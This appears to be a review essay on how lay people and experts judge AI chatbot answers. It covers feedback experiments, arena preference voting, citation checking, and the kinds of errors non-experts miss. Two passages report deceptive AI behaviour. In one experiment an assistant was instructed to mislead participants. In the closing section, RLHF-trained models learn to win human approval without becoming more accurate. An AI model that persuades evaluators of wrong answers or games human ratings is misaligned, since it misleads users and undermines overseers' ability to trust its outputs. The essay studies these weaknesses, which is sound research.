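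Feedback did not make people as cautious as they should have been. In the first experiment, 61% of participants sided with an assistant they had just seen fail four times in a row. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance because they were initially so unsure. When the assistant had been right half the time, no better than a coin toss, 80% sided with it.

The result without feedback is partly due to the experiment's design. Participants felt sure of their answers to the first four questions, but two of those answers were right and two were wrong. An assistant that was always right and one that was always wrong would therefore each disagree with them twice. Anyone who judged the assistant by how often it agreed with them could not tell the difference. On easier subjects, where people's confident answers are usually right, disagreement would be a better sign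 that the assistant was wrong. Jones and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which people guessed the dates of historical events and, without any feedback, learned which human advisers were good. In that experiment, an adviser could give an obviously absurd date.

Non-experts may have difficulty falling back on their experience with a source. They learn about an assistant from experience only if they find out whether its earlier answers were right, and they often lack the knowledge to do that.

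### What participants noticed

Participants without feedback were harder to persuade when the assistant was wrong. When it disagreed with them in the first four conversations of the second experiment, it persuaded them 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. Afterwards they rated how often it had said incorrect things, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.0 for the assistant that was always right, and 4.0 for both the one that was always wrong and the one that was right half of the time. They had resisted some of the false claims, yet on the fifth question they trusted the assistant as much as anyone else did. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

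Participants who received feedback recognised the bad assistant more clearly, rating how often it was wrong at 5.6, but they could not tell why it was wrong. They considered honest error (5.7) about as likely as an instruction to mislead them (5.9), although the researchers had given it such an instruction. In Hendriks and colleagues' terms, they could see that the assistant was untrustworthy but not whether it lacked expertise or integrity. The difference matters because an adviser who is merely bad at physics may be fine on other subjects, but one who is trying to deceive is not safe on any.

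Trust in the assistant was high from the start. In a fourth experiment, online participants talked to either GPT-5 or another person. The researchers did not tell them which, but 94% of those who had talked to GPT-5 correctly judged afterwards that it was an AI. In the first conversation, when the adviser disagreed with them, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of participants and human advisers persuaded 50%. Faith in AI may partly explain the difference, but GPT-5 also wrote messages about four times as long as the humans' and used far more mathematics. In the third experiment, instead of having a conversation, some participants saw only a one-line hint, labelled as coming from an AI assistant, that gave the supposedly correct answer. The hints persuaded 17% on the final question, compared with 42% for conversations, so the arguments seem to have persuaded more people than the AI label did.

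Across the experiments, students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly, but the assistant persuaded them just as easily as other students. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", however, so the experiments provide little evidence about real experts. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

Participants had no financial stake in their answers, and all five conversations took place in one sitting. The assistants, unusually, argued for whatever answer the researchers assigned. Above all, participants were not allowed to look anything up, so they could not read laterally. Outside the laboratory, users who check some of a chatbot's answers elsewhere can get their own feedback on its accuracy, but only if they think to check an assistant they already trust.

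## Do expert and general users reward different features of AI answers?

People who vote for one chatbot answer over another often never find out which was right, and their votes do not record their reasons. One voter may have caught an error in the losing answer, while another just liked the winner's longer list of references. With thousands of votes, however, researchers can estimate which features tend to go with winning. They have done this for a website open to everyone and for one that recruited scientists, and the two groups appear to reward different features.

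### How votes become rankings

LMArena started out as Chatbot Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes how the site collects anonymous votes and analyses them with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into scores. The method gives each AI model a strength, β, and assumes that the probability of one model beating another depends only on the gap between their strengths:

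P(model 1 beats model 2) = σ(β₁ − β₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model has a 50% chance of winning a vote against a model of equal strength, 62% if its strength is 0.5 higher, and 73% if it is 1 higher. The site calculates the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. It can then rank two models that were never compared directly, as long as both were compared with some of the same models.

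A high score shows that voters like a model's answers, for whatever reason. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group behind Chatbot Arena tried to separate style from substance by adding a term for each feature of presentation. With one feature, the equation becomes:

P(model 1 beats model 2) = σ(β₁ − β₂ + γz)

Here z is how much more of the feature, such as length, model 1's answer has than model 2's. The style coefficient, γ, is the change in the log-odds of winning for each extra unit of z while the models' strengths stay the same. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing.)

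Suppose two models are equally strong, but one gives an answer one unit longer. The longer answer wins 58% of the time with a coefficient of 0.33, roughly the figure for general users below, and 54% of the time with a coefficient of 0.141, the figure for researchers.

### What one unit means

LMSYS measures the difference in length between two answers by dividing it by their combined length. A gap of 20 tokens (the fragments of words that language models process) is therefore 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS then normalises these ratios so that the coefficients for different features are comparable. Normalising usually means dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely values spread, so one unit of length difference is a typical difference between answers on that website.

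Both analyses compared below follow this approach, but one unit could still represent a larger difference in length on one site than on the other. Suppose, for illustration, that the standard deviation of the ratio is 0.30 on the first site and 0.15 on the second. Coefficients of 0.33 and 0.141 would then equal 1.1 and 0.94 per unit of the raw ratio, so the two groups of voters would be almost equally sensitive to length.

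On Chatbot Arena, LMSYS found a coefficient of 0.249 for length and coefficients of 0.031 or less for lists, headers and bold text. Adjusting for all four moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. But LMSYS warns that length may correlate with quality. An answer that works through a problem step by step will be longer and may well be better, so a positive coefficient does not prove that voters made a mistake.

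Voters show similar preferences in newer and more specialised tasks. In *DSArena* (2026), which compares AI agents that analyse data, voters chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time and the report with more pages 68.9% of the time. These percentages are not adjusted for how good the agents were.

### General users and researchers

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed votes on chatbots that search the web and cite what they find. Over seven weeks in 2025, their site drew 11,650 users from 136 countries and collected more than 12,000 votes. Anyone could take part, so the voters surely included some people who knew the subject they asked about.

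In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set up a similar site for questions about scientific literature. They recruited 102 researchers, all graduate students with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and gave each an hour of training. The researchers asked questions, read two long answers with citations and voted. The site has collected more than 20,000 votes.

The table gives the coefficients from both papers. The win rates are new calculations for two equally strong models whose answers differ by one unit.

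| Feature of the answer | Search Arena, general users | SciArena, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 (58%) | 0.141 (54%) |
| Number of citations | 0.209 (55%) | 0.039 (51%) |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 (57%) | 0.155 (54%) |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 (57%) | −0.154 (46%), including contradicting ones |
| Citations that contradict the claim | No significant effect | Counted in the row above |

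Miroyan and colleagues used language models to split answers into claims, compare each claim with the web page it cited, and label whether the citation supported the claim. A link to an article about tyres would count as irrelevant if it were attached to a sentence about V-engines. General users preferred answers with more irrelevant citations almost as strongly as they preferred answers with more supporting ones. Similarly, most of Lucassen's college students failed to notice that an article on comets had the references for one on the Pope.

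Researchers favoured answers with supporting citations and voted against those with irrelevant or contradicting ones. This is the most interesting difference between researchers and general users because the two groups' coefficients have opposite signs, which a difference in unit size can't explain.

The two studies are only roughly comparable, though. Miroyan and colleagues labelled citations in only about 800 conversations, and many of the irrelevant ones were near misses, where the answer cited a page on a related topic or drew an inference that strayed slightly from the page. These are much harder to spot than an obvious mismatch like the Pope example. Zhao and colleagues labelled citations in 3,000 votes but combined irrelevant and contradictory citations, which Miroyan and colleagues kept separate. If researchers object mainly to contradictions, the combined figure doesn't show how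 they feel about citations that are merely irrelevant.

### Is expertise the reason?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that their voters are less biased towards longer answers and provide more reliable data. But the two sites differed in several ways besides who voted.

SciArena instructs models to write plain text, then has another language model remove any formatting that remains. This probably explains little of the difference in length coefficients. On Chatbot Arena, the length coefficient was 0.267 when LMSYS adjusted for length alone and 0.249 when it also adjusted for formatting, so formatting had little to do with the preference for longer answers. Removing formatting could still matter because a long answer is more tiring to read without headings.

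SciArena also gives both models the same 30 passages from scientific papers. On Search Arena, each model runs its own search, so an extra citation may mean the search went well. Perplexity's Sonar Pro model won 63.9% of its contests when it drew on more search results and 57.6% when it drew on fewer. The Bradley-Terry strengths account for how well each model searches on average, but not for how well it searches on a particular question. General users might therefore have preferred heavily cited answers partly because they contained better information.

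This could partly explain why the sign changes for irrelevant citations. A rich search may produce a better answer that also includes some irrelevant citations. When both models start from the same passages, an irrelevant citation is more likely to mean only that the model misread a paper.

Differences in the questions probably don't explain why researchers care less about length than general users do. When Miroyan and colleagues looked only at requests for a specific fact, general users' length coefficient fell by about half, to 0.156, close to the researchers' 0.141. But most SciArena questions ask for explanations of concepts or overviews of a field, which resemble the requests for which general users care more about length.

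Some differences are hard to separate from the effects of expertise. A researcher may recognise a cited paper and know, without opening it, that it is about something else. That would take domain expertise, but it is a different skill from checking the claim, and how often experts open a source is a separate question. The hour of training may also have made the researchers more careful than they would be on their own.

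Zhao and colleagues had a second researcher from a similar field judge 400 of the comparisons, and the two agreed 82% of the time. On Search Arena, three experts judged 100 comparisons and agreed with the original users' votes 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Even high agreement doesn't establish that the winning answers were right, since two researchers can both prefer thorough answers and miss the same mistake. Three members of the SciArena team also reviewed 150 votes from the wider scientific community, but they could not judge 17 of them because they did not know the subject.

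These analyses are all correlational, whereas an experiment can change one feature of an answer and leave the rest alone. Wu and Aji took a step in this direction in *Style Over Substance* by giving crowd-sourced and expert annotators answers with deliberate flaws.

### Fewer citations, more sources

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* and reached a different conclusion about length and the number of citations. They estimated the effects of several features at once, including two that Zhao and colleagues had not measured.

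The first is the diversity of the sources an answer cites. An answer that cites eight papers once each has high diversity, and citing each paper twice would double the number of citations without changing the diversity. The second is unique content, the share of an answer's meaning that doesn't appear in the other answer.

Hou and colleagues also analysed 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a collection of research questions for which annotators with PhD-level training judged pairs of answers. The table shows how much an answer's chance of winning changes, in percentage points, when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival.

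| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Diversity of cited sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| Unique content | +4.2 | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Citations that don't match the reference list | Not measured | −10.1 |

On SciArena, answers with more citations were less likely to win, and length made no detectable difference. The length result appears to contradict Zhao and colleagues' positive coefficient of 0.141, which is worth about 3.5 percentage points in an even contest. That value lies outside Hou and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for length, which runs from −3.4 to +1.0 points, so the imprecision of their estimate alone does not explain the difference.

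The most likely explanation is that the analyses measure different things. Suppose one answer makes five points in 500 words and another makes three points in 300. If researchers choose the first for its two extra points, an analysis that includes length but not content will make it look as if they chose it for its length. Hou and colleagues included both, so their figure for length roughly reflects how much researchers value extra words that add nothing new. These researchers seem to place no value on such words.

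Zhao and colleagues' small positive coefficient for citations likewise combines the benefit of citing more sources with any cost of citing too often. Hou and colleagues separated the two, and their negative figure is for additional citations that don't make the sources more diverse. Every answer in the analysis had at least one reference, so the figure doesn't show that researchers would prefer an answer with none.

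Hou and colleagues also measured length by the difference in characters rather than LMSYS's ratio, and they left out ties, which Zhao and colleagues had split evenly between the two models. Running the new analysis on the same votes with and without unique content would show how much of the discrepancy that variable explains.

Neither result shows that researchers check whether answers are true. Unique content can be false, and Hou and colleagues did not measure whether citations supported the answers' claims. The finding that researchers penalise bad citations still comes only from Zhao and colleagues' analysis.

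In ResearchQA, length had by far the largest effect of any feature, which is a reason not to assume that experts ignore it. But every comparison involved the same two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the analysis did not adjust for which of them wrote each answer. If one model's answers were both longer and better, the measured effect of length would include the effect of their quality. The annotators also penalised mismatches between citations and the reference list, which anyone can spot by comparing the two, without knowing the subject.

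### When both groups judge the same answers

A fairer test is to show experts and lay people the same answers. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) did this with replies to people in distress. GPT-5.6 replied to Reddit posts in its normal style, as a friend, and as a therapist. The researchers then looked for "endorsement", meaning agreement with the poster's explanation of events or moral judgement of other people. If someone writes that their sister forgot their birthday because she is selfish, a reply can say that the hurt is understandable without agreeing that the sister is selfish.

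In AI models' ratings of a larger set of replies, the friend style contained more endorsement than the therapist style and did less to offer another view of the situation. Yet 94 lay raters found the two about equally helpful, averaging 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a 0-to-4 scale. Although the raters had a list of behaviours to look for, including endorsement, by majority vote they caught only 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained annotators had both identified.

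The lay raters evidently had trouble seeing a difference that trained people could see, which may be why it didn't affect their ratings. But Chi and colleagues did not ask the trained annotators how helpful the replies were, so the study can't show that experts would have preferred the therapist. Endorsement also isn't always bad, since the sister may in fact be selfish. Even the two trained annotators agreed only moderately about endorsement, scoring 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

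In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), experts and general reviewers both rated the quality of AI models' work. The task was to plan and carry out an analysis of gene activity that might predict which lung cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. Six models each attempted it with and without a package of instructions and tools for medical research. Two experts and four reviewers with a general biomedical background rated the 21 results, and each result received two expert ratings and two general ratings.

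Experts and non-experts sometimes disagreed sharply. With the package, Kimi K2.6's rating rose by 1.68 points out of 7 among non-experts but did not change among experts. GLM-5.1's rating rose by half a point among experts and fell by 0.17 among non-experts. Yao and colleagues suggest that non-experts rewarded clarity and usability, while experts gave more weight to sample size, statistical assumptions and whether the conclusions were overstated.

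The data hardly support that interpretation, though it is plausible. The two groups filled in different questionnaires. Non-experts rated clarity and practical usability, among other things, while experts rated the statistics and the study design, so the questionnaires themselves created some of the contrast. For each of these two models, the comparison uses one result without the package and two with it. The experts also barely agreed with each other. Their overall ratings of the same result differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39 points by which they preferred results produced with the package. The standard measure of their agreement was −0.15, where 1 would be perfect and a value around zero means that one expert's rating is almost no help in predicting the other's. All the authors work for AIPOCH, the company behind the package.

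### What people ask for before they see an answer

Votes and ratings show what people reward after seeing an answer. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) had people write criteria for a good answer before seeing one. The participants were five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay people who had previously had help from a dietitian or a tutor. Each person wrote criteria for three requests, then read answers from three AI models and revised the criteria.

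Experts drew on knowledge that was not in the request. For a request about breakfast cereal, one dietitian wanted the recommended cereals to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre. A lay participant wanted the answer to list every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. For weight loss, a dietitian ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, while a lay participant asked for examples of foods high in protein and low in sugar.

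Lay people put more emphasis on layout and ease of understanding, and often asked for bullet points, clear headings or pictures. Some of their criteria also concerned content, such as a list of ingredients or examples of food. The dietitian's criteria could expose bad advice, but an answer could meet the lay participant's criteria and still recommend an unsuitable cereal.

Lay people have good reason to care about clarity, because they have to use the advice. Some of their criteria described needs that an expert might overlook, such as food that fits their budget. A general user who votes for the clearer of two answers is judging well if both are correct, but not if the clearer one is wrong.

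Szymanski and colleagues studied ten experts and ten lay people, so their results are better at showing what kinds of criteria people write than how common each kind is. The answers also came from 2024 models, including GPT-4o. One result is still relevant to interpreting preference votes. After people had seen the answers, their criteria became more alike, because everyone started to write about features of those answers. The study also found that experts added criteria in response to errors, while lay people added them in response to gaps.

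Voters on an arena always see the answers first. If this keeps experts from thinking of criteria they would otherwise have set, some of what they know may never affect the result. For example, a dietitian who would have asked for a limit on added sugar might not think of it when comparing two polished answers that both leave it out.

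## Which errors in AI answers do non-experts miss?

An answer about breakfast cereal can give the wrong limit for added sugar or leave the limit out. Someone who knows nothing about nutrition could miss the wrong limit because they don't know the right one, and could miss the omission because they don't know the answer should include a limit.

The table sorts errors by what an evaluator needs in order to see them, using the question of why some cars have V-engines.

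| Kind of error | Example | What it takes to see it |
|---|---|---|
| False statement that fits the rest | "V-engines suit cars with plenty of room for the engine" | Knowing the fact, or being able to work it out |
| Invalid step | "A V-engine is shorter than an inline engine, so it is narrower too" | Following the reasoning and testing whether the conclusion follows |
| Omission | Nothing about V-engines costing more to build | Knowing what a complete answer contains |
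| Citation that doesn't support the claim | A true sentence with a link to a page about tyres | Opening the page and understanding it |
| Right in general, wrong for the case | A V-engine for a car whose engine bay is long but narrow | Knowing the case and which of its details matter |

Most studies don't distinguish between these kinds of errors. Many also tested students or programmers who knew something about the subject, so people who know nothing about it would presumably miss more.

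### False statements that fit the rest

In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023) had about 100 physics students at the University of Göttingen rate answers to three mechanics questions. Each question came with four answers, all labelled as ChatGPT's. ChatGPT wrote three of them, which were wrong, imprecise, incomplete or misleading. The researchers wrote the other, a correct sample solution.

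Most of the students had seen the first question and its solution a few weeks earlier, and they had little trouble with it. They rated the sample solution 4.03 out of 5 for accuracy, while the published averages imply a rating of about 2.1 for ChatGPT's answers. On the first two questions, students who expected to do well if asked the question in an exam also saw a bigger difference between the right answer and the wrong ones.

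The third question, which was new to most of them, asked why scraps of paper at the bottom of a glass of water collect in the middle when the water is stirred. Friction slows the water near the bottom, which sets up a secondary flow that runs inwards along the bottom and carries the scraps with it. One of ChatGPT's answers said that stirring pushes the scraps up, that they sink again because they are heavier than water, and that they settle in the middle through a "natural balancing of the currents". Wet paper does sink, and the answer is coherent, but it doesn't explain why the scraps end up in the middle.

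Of all the wrong answers in the study, this one received ratings closest to the sample solution's. Students rated its language about as highly as the sample solution's but its accuracy significantly lower, so Dahlkemper and colleagues overstate their result when they write in their abstract that it did "just as good". On this question, however, students who expected to do well were hardly better than the others at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

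Seeing four answers side by side must have helped the students, because they could notice that the answers disagreed, whereas a chatbot user normally sees only one. The ratings also don't show what share of errors the students missed, but two later studies give counts.

In *VArsity* (2025), 30 students on a power engineering course looked for mistakes in a solution by OpenAI's o1 model that contained three. Eleven students found all three, five found two, seven found one and seven found none, so they missed 40 out of 90, or 44%. One student first solved the problem without looking at the AI's solution, got the same wrong answer and didn't know what to do next.

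In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025), students received AI feedback on their work on physics problems. Two human raters later found errors in 13 of the 64 pieces of feedback, but only two students mentioned an error in their written comments. Students who got wrong feedback rated its correctness at 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.3 for those who got correct feedback. Only nine students in that comparison got wrong feedback, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Some students may also have noticed a mistake without writing it down.

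Chatbots have become much better at physics since 2023, but *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) reports that current models can be very accurate on average and still fail completely on particular questions. When they fail, they tend to pick the same wrong option each time. A student who repeats a question to check the answer may therefore get the same wrong answer and feel reassured.

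### Medical answers

The best-known result about lay people comes from medicine. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply, and had the language model GPT-3 answer them. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate. The researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and 44% as low.

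They ran three experiments with about 100 people each. In the second, participants read a mix of doctors' answers and both kinds of AI answer without knowing who had written them.

| Average rating by lay people | Doctors | AI, low accuracy | AI, high accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid (yes or no) | 81% | 87% | 95% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.06 | 4.26 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.77 | 4.03 |
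| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 3.85 | 4.00 |
| Easy to understand (1–5) | 3.97 | 4.48 | 4.58 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers at least as highly as the doctors' answers on every line. (The differences between those two columns were not statistically significant, except for understanding.)

The 87% can't be read as the share of errors that lay people missed, because an answer could be rated "low accuracy" without being false. Each physician could vote yes, maybe or no, and an answer with three maybes and one yes counted as low accuracy. The physicians also seem to have known that an AI had written the answers. Shekar and colleagues had six other physicians judge AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Physicians who did know the source marked the AI answers down. Some of the low-accuracy answers may therefore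 have been more accurate than their rating suggests.

The doctors' answers did not set a high standard either. They were short replies on a web forum, some were hard to follow, and one, about taping fingers for American football, contained several spelling mistakes. Clarity might explain the AI's advantage, but length can't, since all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words.

Physicians had sorted the AI answers into accurate and doubtful, but lay people judged the accurate ones valid only 8 percentage points more often. The study is good evidence that lay people give doubtful medical answers nearly as much credit as sound ones, but weaker evidence about how many outright errors they would accept. It also used GPT-3, which is now very old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they write at least as clearly.

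### Invalid steps

Readers who don't know the subject can sometimes catch bad inferences, because the premises and the conclusion are both on the page. But even people who know the subject often miss them.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result. Judging one takes the same kind of thinking as judging a step in an argument, because the programmer has to ask whether it follows from what the program does. Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect.

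The hardest example involved a program that returns the numbers two lists have in common, each listed once. The incorrect assertion built its own list to compare with the result but did not remove duplicates. If the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4, the program correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion passes only if it returns two. Only 10% of the participants who saw this example spotted the problem.

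Ten more programmers thought aloud while doing the task. They often compared the assertion with the program's description piece by piece. This works well when a requirement is missing, but less well when every requirement seems to be there and one of them doesn't work. A counterexample like the one above would expose the error, but people mostly tried counterexamples after they suspected a problem. In the main experiment, participants who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted one took 97.

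Kaufman and colleagues chose functions for which older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had produced both a correct and an incorrect assertion, so the result doesn't show how often a current model makes such errors. People missed a similar share in an earlier study of whole answers, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), in which 12 participants overlooked 39% of ChatGPT's incorrect answers to programming questions. Seven of them said its logical explanations and readable solutions had made them believe a wrong answer.

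Someone who checks only the final answer can miss invalid steps. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* warns that a chatbot's correct answer to a physics question can come with flawed reasoning. A student who looks up the answer, sees that the chatbot's matches and learns its flawed explanation may do worse on the next question.

### Omissions

To notice an omission, readers need their own idea of what the answer should contain. A patient who asks two questions and gets a reply to only one will notice even without medical knowledge, but will find it much harder to notice that an answer leaves out a side effect they have never heard of.

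The clearest figure comes from physicians, and a comparable one for lay people is hard to find. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper about AI-written clinical notes, cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI drafts of messages to patients, with errors planted by the researchers. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. Patients would probably catch fewer of the omissions that depend on medical knowledge, but they might be better than a busy physician at noticing omissions that concern their own question.

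Kaufman and colleagues also asked the programmers to rate how completely each assertion described what the program does. A correct assertion can still cover only half of the cases, for example by checking the result only when a program returns "yes". Participants were only slightly able to judge completeness, since their ratings of the correct assertions had a correlation of just 0.18 with an independent measure of how many bugs each one would catch.

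Comparing two answers can help, but only if one of them makes the point that the other leaves out.

### Citations that don't support the claim

Non-experts have the best chance of catching citations that don't support the claims they're attached to, because they can often check this without knowing whether the claim is true. They may still struggle with a technical paper, but anyone can see when a page cited for a claim about engines covers only tyres.

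Non-experts have to open a cited page to find out whether it supports the answer, but a citation can increase trust even if nobody opens it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when they were random rather than relevant. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though they may have checked because they were already suspicious.

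*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) describes a larger experiment with a sample representative of the US population. It was preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to their analysis in advance. Links and citations increased trust in AI search results, even when the AI had got them wrong or made them up. Similarly, general users in the Search Arena analysis favoured answers with more irrelevant citations.

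These results all concern trust or preference, so we can't use them to calculate the share of bad citations that readers miss. The closest figure comes from Lucassen's experiment with swapped references, where only six of the 23 students noticed the swaps. Those mismatches were far cruder than a typical chatbot error, such as citing a real paper on the right topic that doesn't quite say what the answer claims.

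### Advice that is wrong for the case

Recommending ibuprofen for a headache is reasonable unless the patient takes blood thinners. A pharmacist knows why blood thinners matter here, but a patient who doesn't may not mention them to the chatbot, and then sees nothing wrong with the answer.

None of these studies measured how often people miss this kind of mismatch. Shekar and colleagues studied the most similar setting, but their participants judged answers to other people's questions. The researchers also point out that a real doctor would often ask for more information before replying.

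People's ratings of how well advice fits someone's situation may have little to do with the advice itself. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) asked 285 American adults to rate this fit in scenarios such as whether to pay off an expensive debt. Each scenario had three versions of the advice, written in the neutral, analytical style of an AI assistant, the style of a certified financial planner or the style of an online forum. The facts, numbers, recommendation and main reasoning were the same in all three, so they fitted the person about equally well. Participants still rated the financial planner version as a better fit than the AI version, by 0.39 standard deviations.

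The study seems to count against the idea that chatbots easily win over non-experts. Participants rated the expert version more favourably on nine of ten measures, including readability, overall quality, trust and the risk of financial harm, but not on how well the advice acknowledged risks. They still preferred the expert version on eight of the ten measures when they weren't told the source, so knowing the source was not the main reason for their preference.

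But the researchers planted no errors and tried to keep the substance equal, so the preference for expert advice was a preference for its style. The researchers, rather than a financial planner, produced the expert version, using drafting and prompting instructions. A chatbot could presumably follow similar instructions while giving bad advice.

The result shows that lay people don't automatically prefer text that sounds like an AI. In the medical study they preferred the AI's answers to the doctors', but in the financial study they preferred the expert style to the AI style. In both studies, the text they liked less was harder to read. Readability doesn't fully explain their preferences, though, because participants found the forum version about as readable as the expert version but trusted it less.

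### Why non-experts feel sure

Readers who miss an error often feel sure about the answer. In a test by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

One reason non-experts miss errors is what Bromme describes as the easiness effect. Scharrer and colleagues tested it in *When science becomes too easy* by comparing popular science articles from the mainstream press with texts for experts. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, lay people who read the easy articles agreed more with the claims, were more confident that they understood the issue and were less likely to say they needed an expert. The researchers think that jargon reminds readers how complicated a subject is, and that without it, readers infer that the subject must be simple because they understood the article.

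The effect concerns how readers judge their own ability, which is different from how much they like a text, and that may be why a difficult text can also be persuasive. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), lay people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than on advice from lawyers. The model's advice was harder to read, scoring 72 on a standard index of difficulty against 57 for the lawyers' advice. The lawyers also tended to hedge and present both sides, which is good legal practice but gives readers less to act on. The study measured willingness to act, so it doesn't show whether participants missed any legal mistakes.

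Longer explanations also make people more confident in an AI's answer. The arena votes could not separate length from quality, but in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of the explanation while keeping the answer the same. Participants saw a question with the AI's answer and estimated the probability that it was correct. The questions were either trivia or multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, which most participants could not have answered alone.

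Answers came with a long explanation (typically between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words), or no explanation, only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in those with none, and most confident in those with a long one.

Longer explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues paired correct and incorrect answers at random and calculated how often a person rated the correct one as more likely to be right. Guessing would give 50%. Participants scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that chance could easily produce. In another experiment, which used the models' ordinary explanations, the figure was about 59%.

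When participants then answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they agreed with the AI 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right 39% of the time. They would therefore have done slightly better by deferring to the AI, even on the answers they doubted.

The researchers chose questions that the models answered correctly only about half to two thirds of the time, so someone used to a more reliable chatbot would naturally have been too confident. This affects the overall level of confidence, but not the comparison between long and short explanations.

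People also expect chatbots to be right, often with good reason. In *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026), 79% of 52 physics students agreed that language models solve introductory physics problems with high accuracy, and 54% agreed that the models can accurately check a student's work for mistakes. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), novice software engineering students rated 82% of 962 AI outputs as perfect and reported major errors in only five. Because the students judged the outputs themselves, we can't tell from their ratings whether the outputs were that good or the students missed errors.

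The people least able to check an AI's answers have the most confidence in it. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a study of scientists who write code for their research, those with less than about four years of programming experience had more confidence in the AI than in themselves, while those with more experience had more confidence in themselves. This may be because beginners use AI for work they couldn't do alone and can't easily check.

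Less experienced developers also seem to check AI-written code less closely. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 developers about their use of such code. About one in ten of those with up to seven years of experience said they read every line thoroughly before running it, compared with about half of those with eight years or more. All but one of the 116 had accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. These are self-reports, and experienced developers may exaggerate their diligence.

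### Training a model on people's judgements

If evaluators accept convincing errors, a model trained on their judgements could become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train on human judgements. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings.

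The first task was to answer a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The researchers trained one version of the model on people's judgements of such arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. The second task was to write a program. The researchers had too few human judgements to train on for this task, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

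They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question, the students had ten, and both groups earned bonuses for correct judgements.

| | Questions, trained on judgements of arguments | Questions, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of answers people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
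| Change in real accuracy | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Share of judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the first kind of training, people were wrong more than half the time. They had not become careless, since readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

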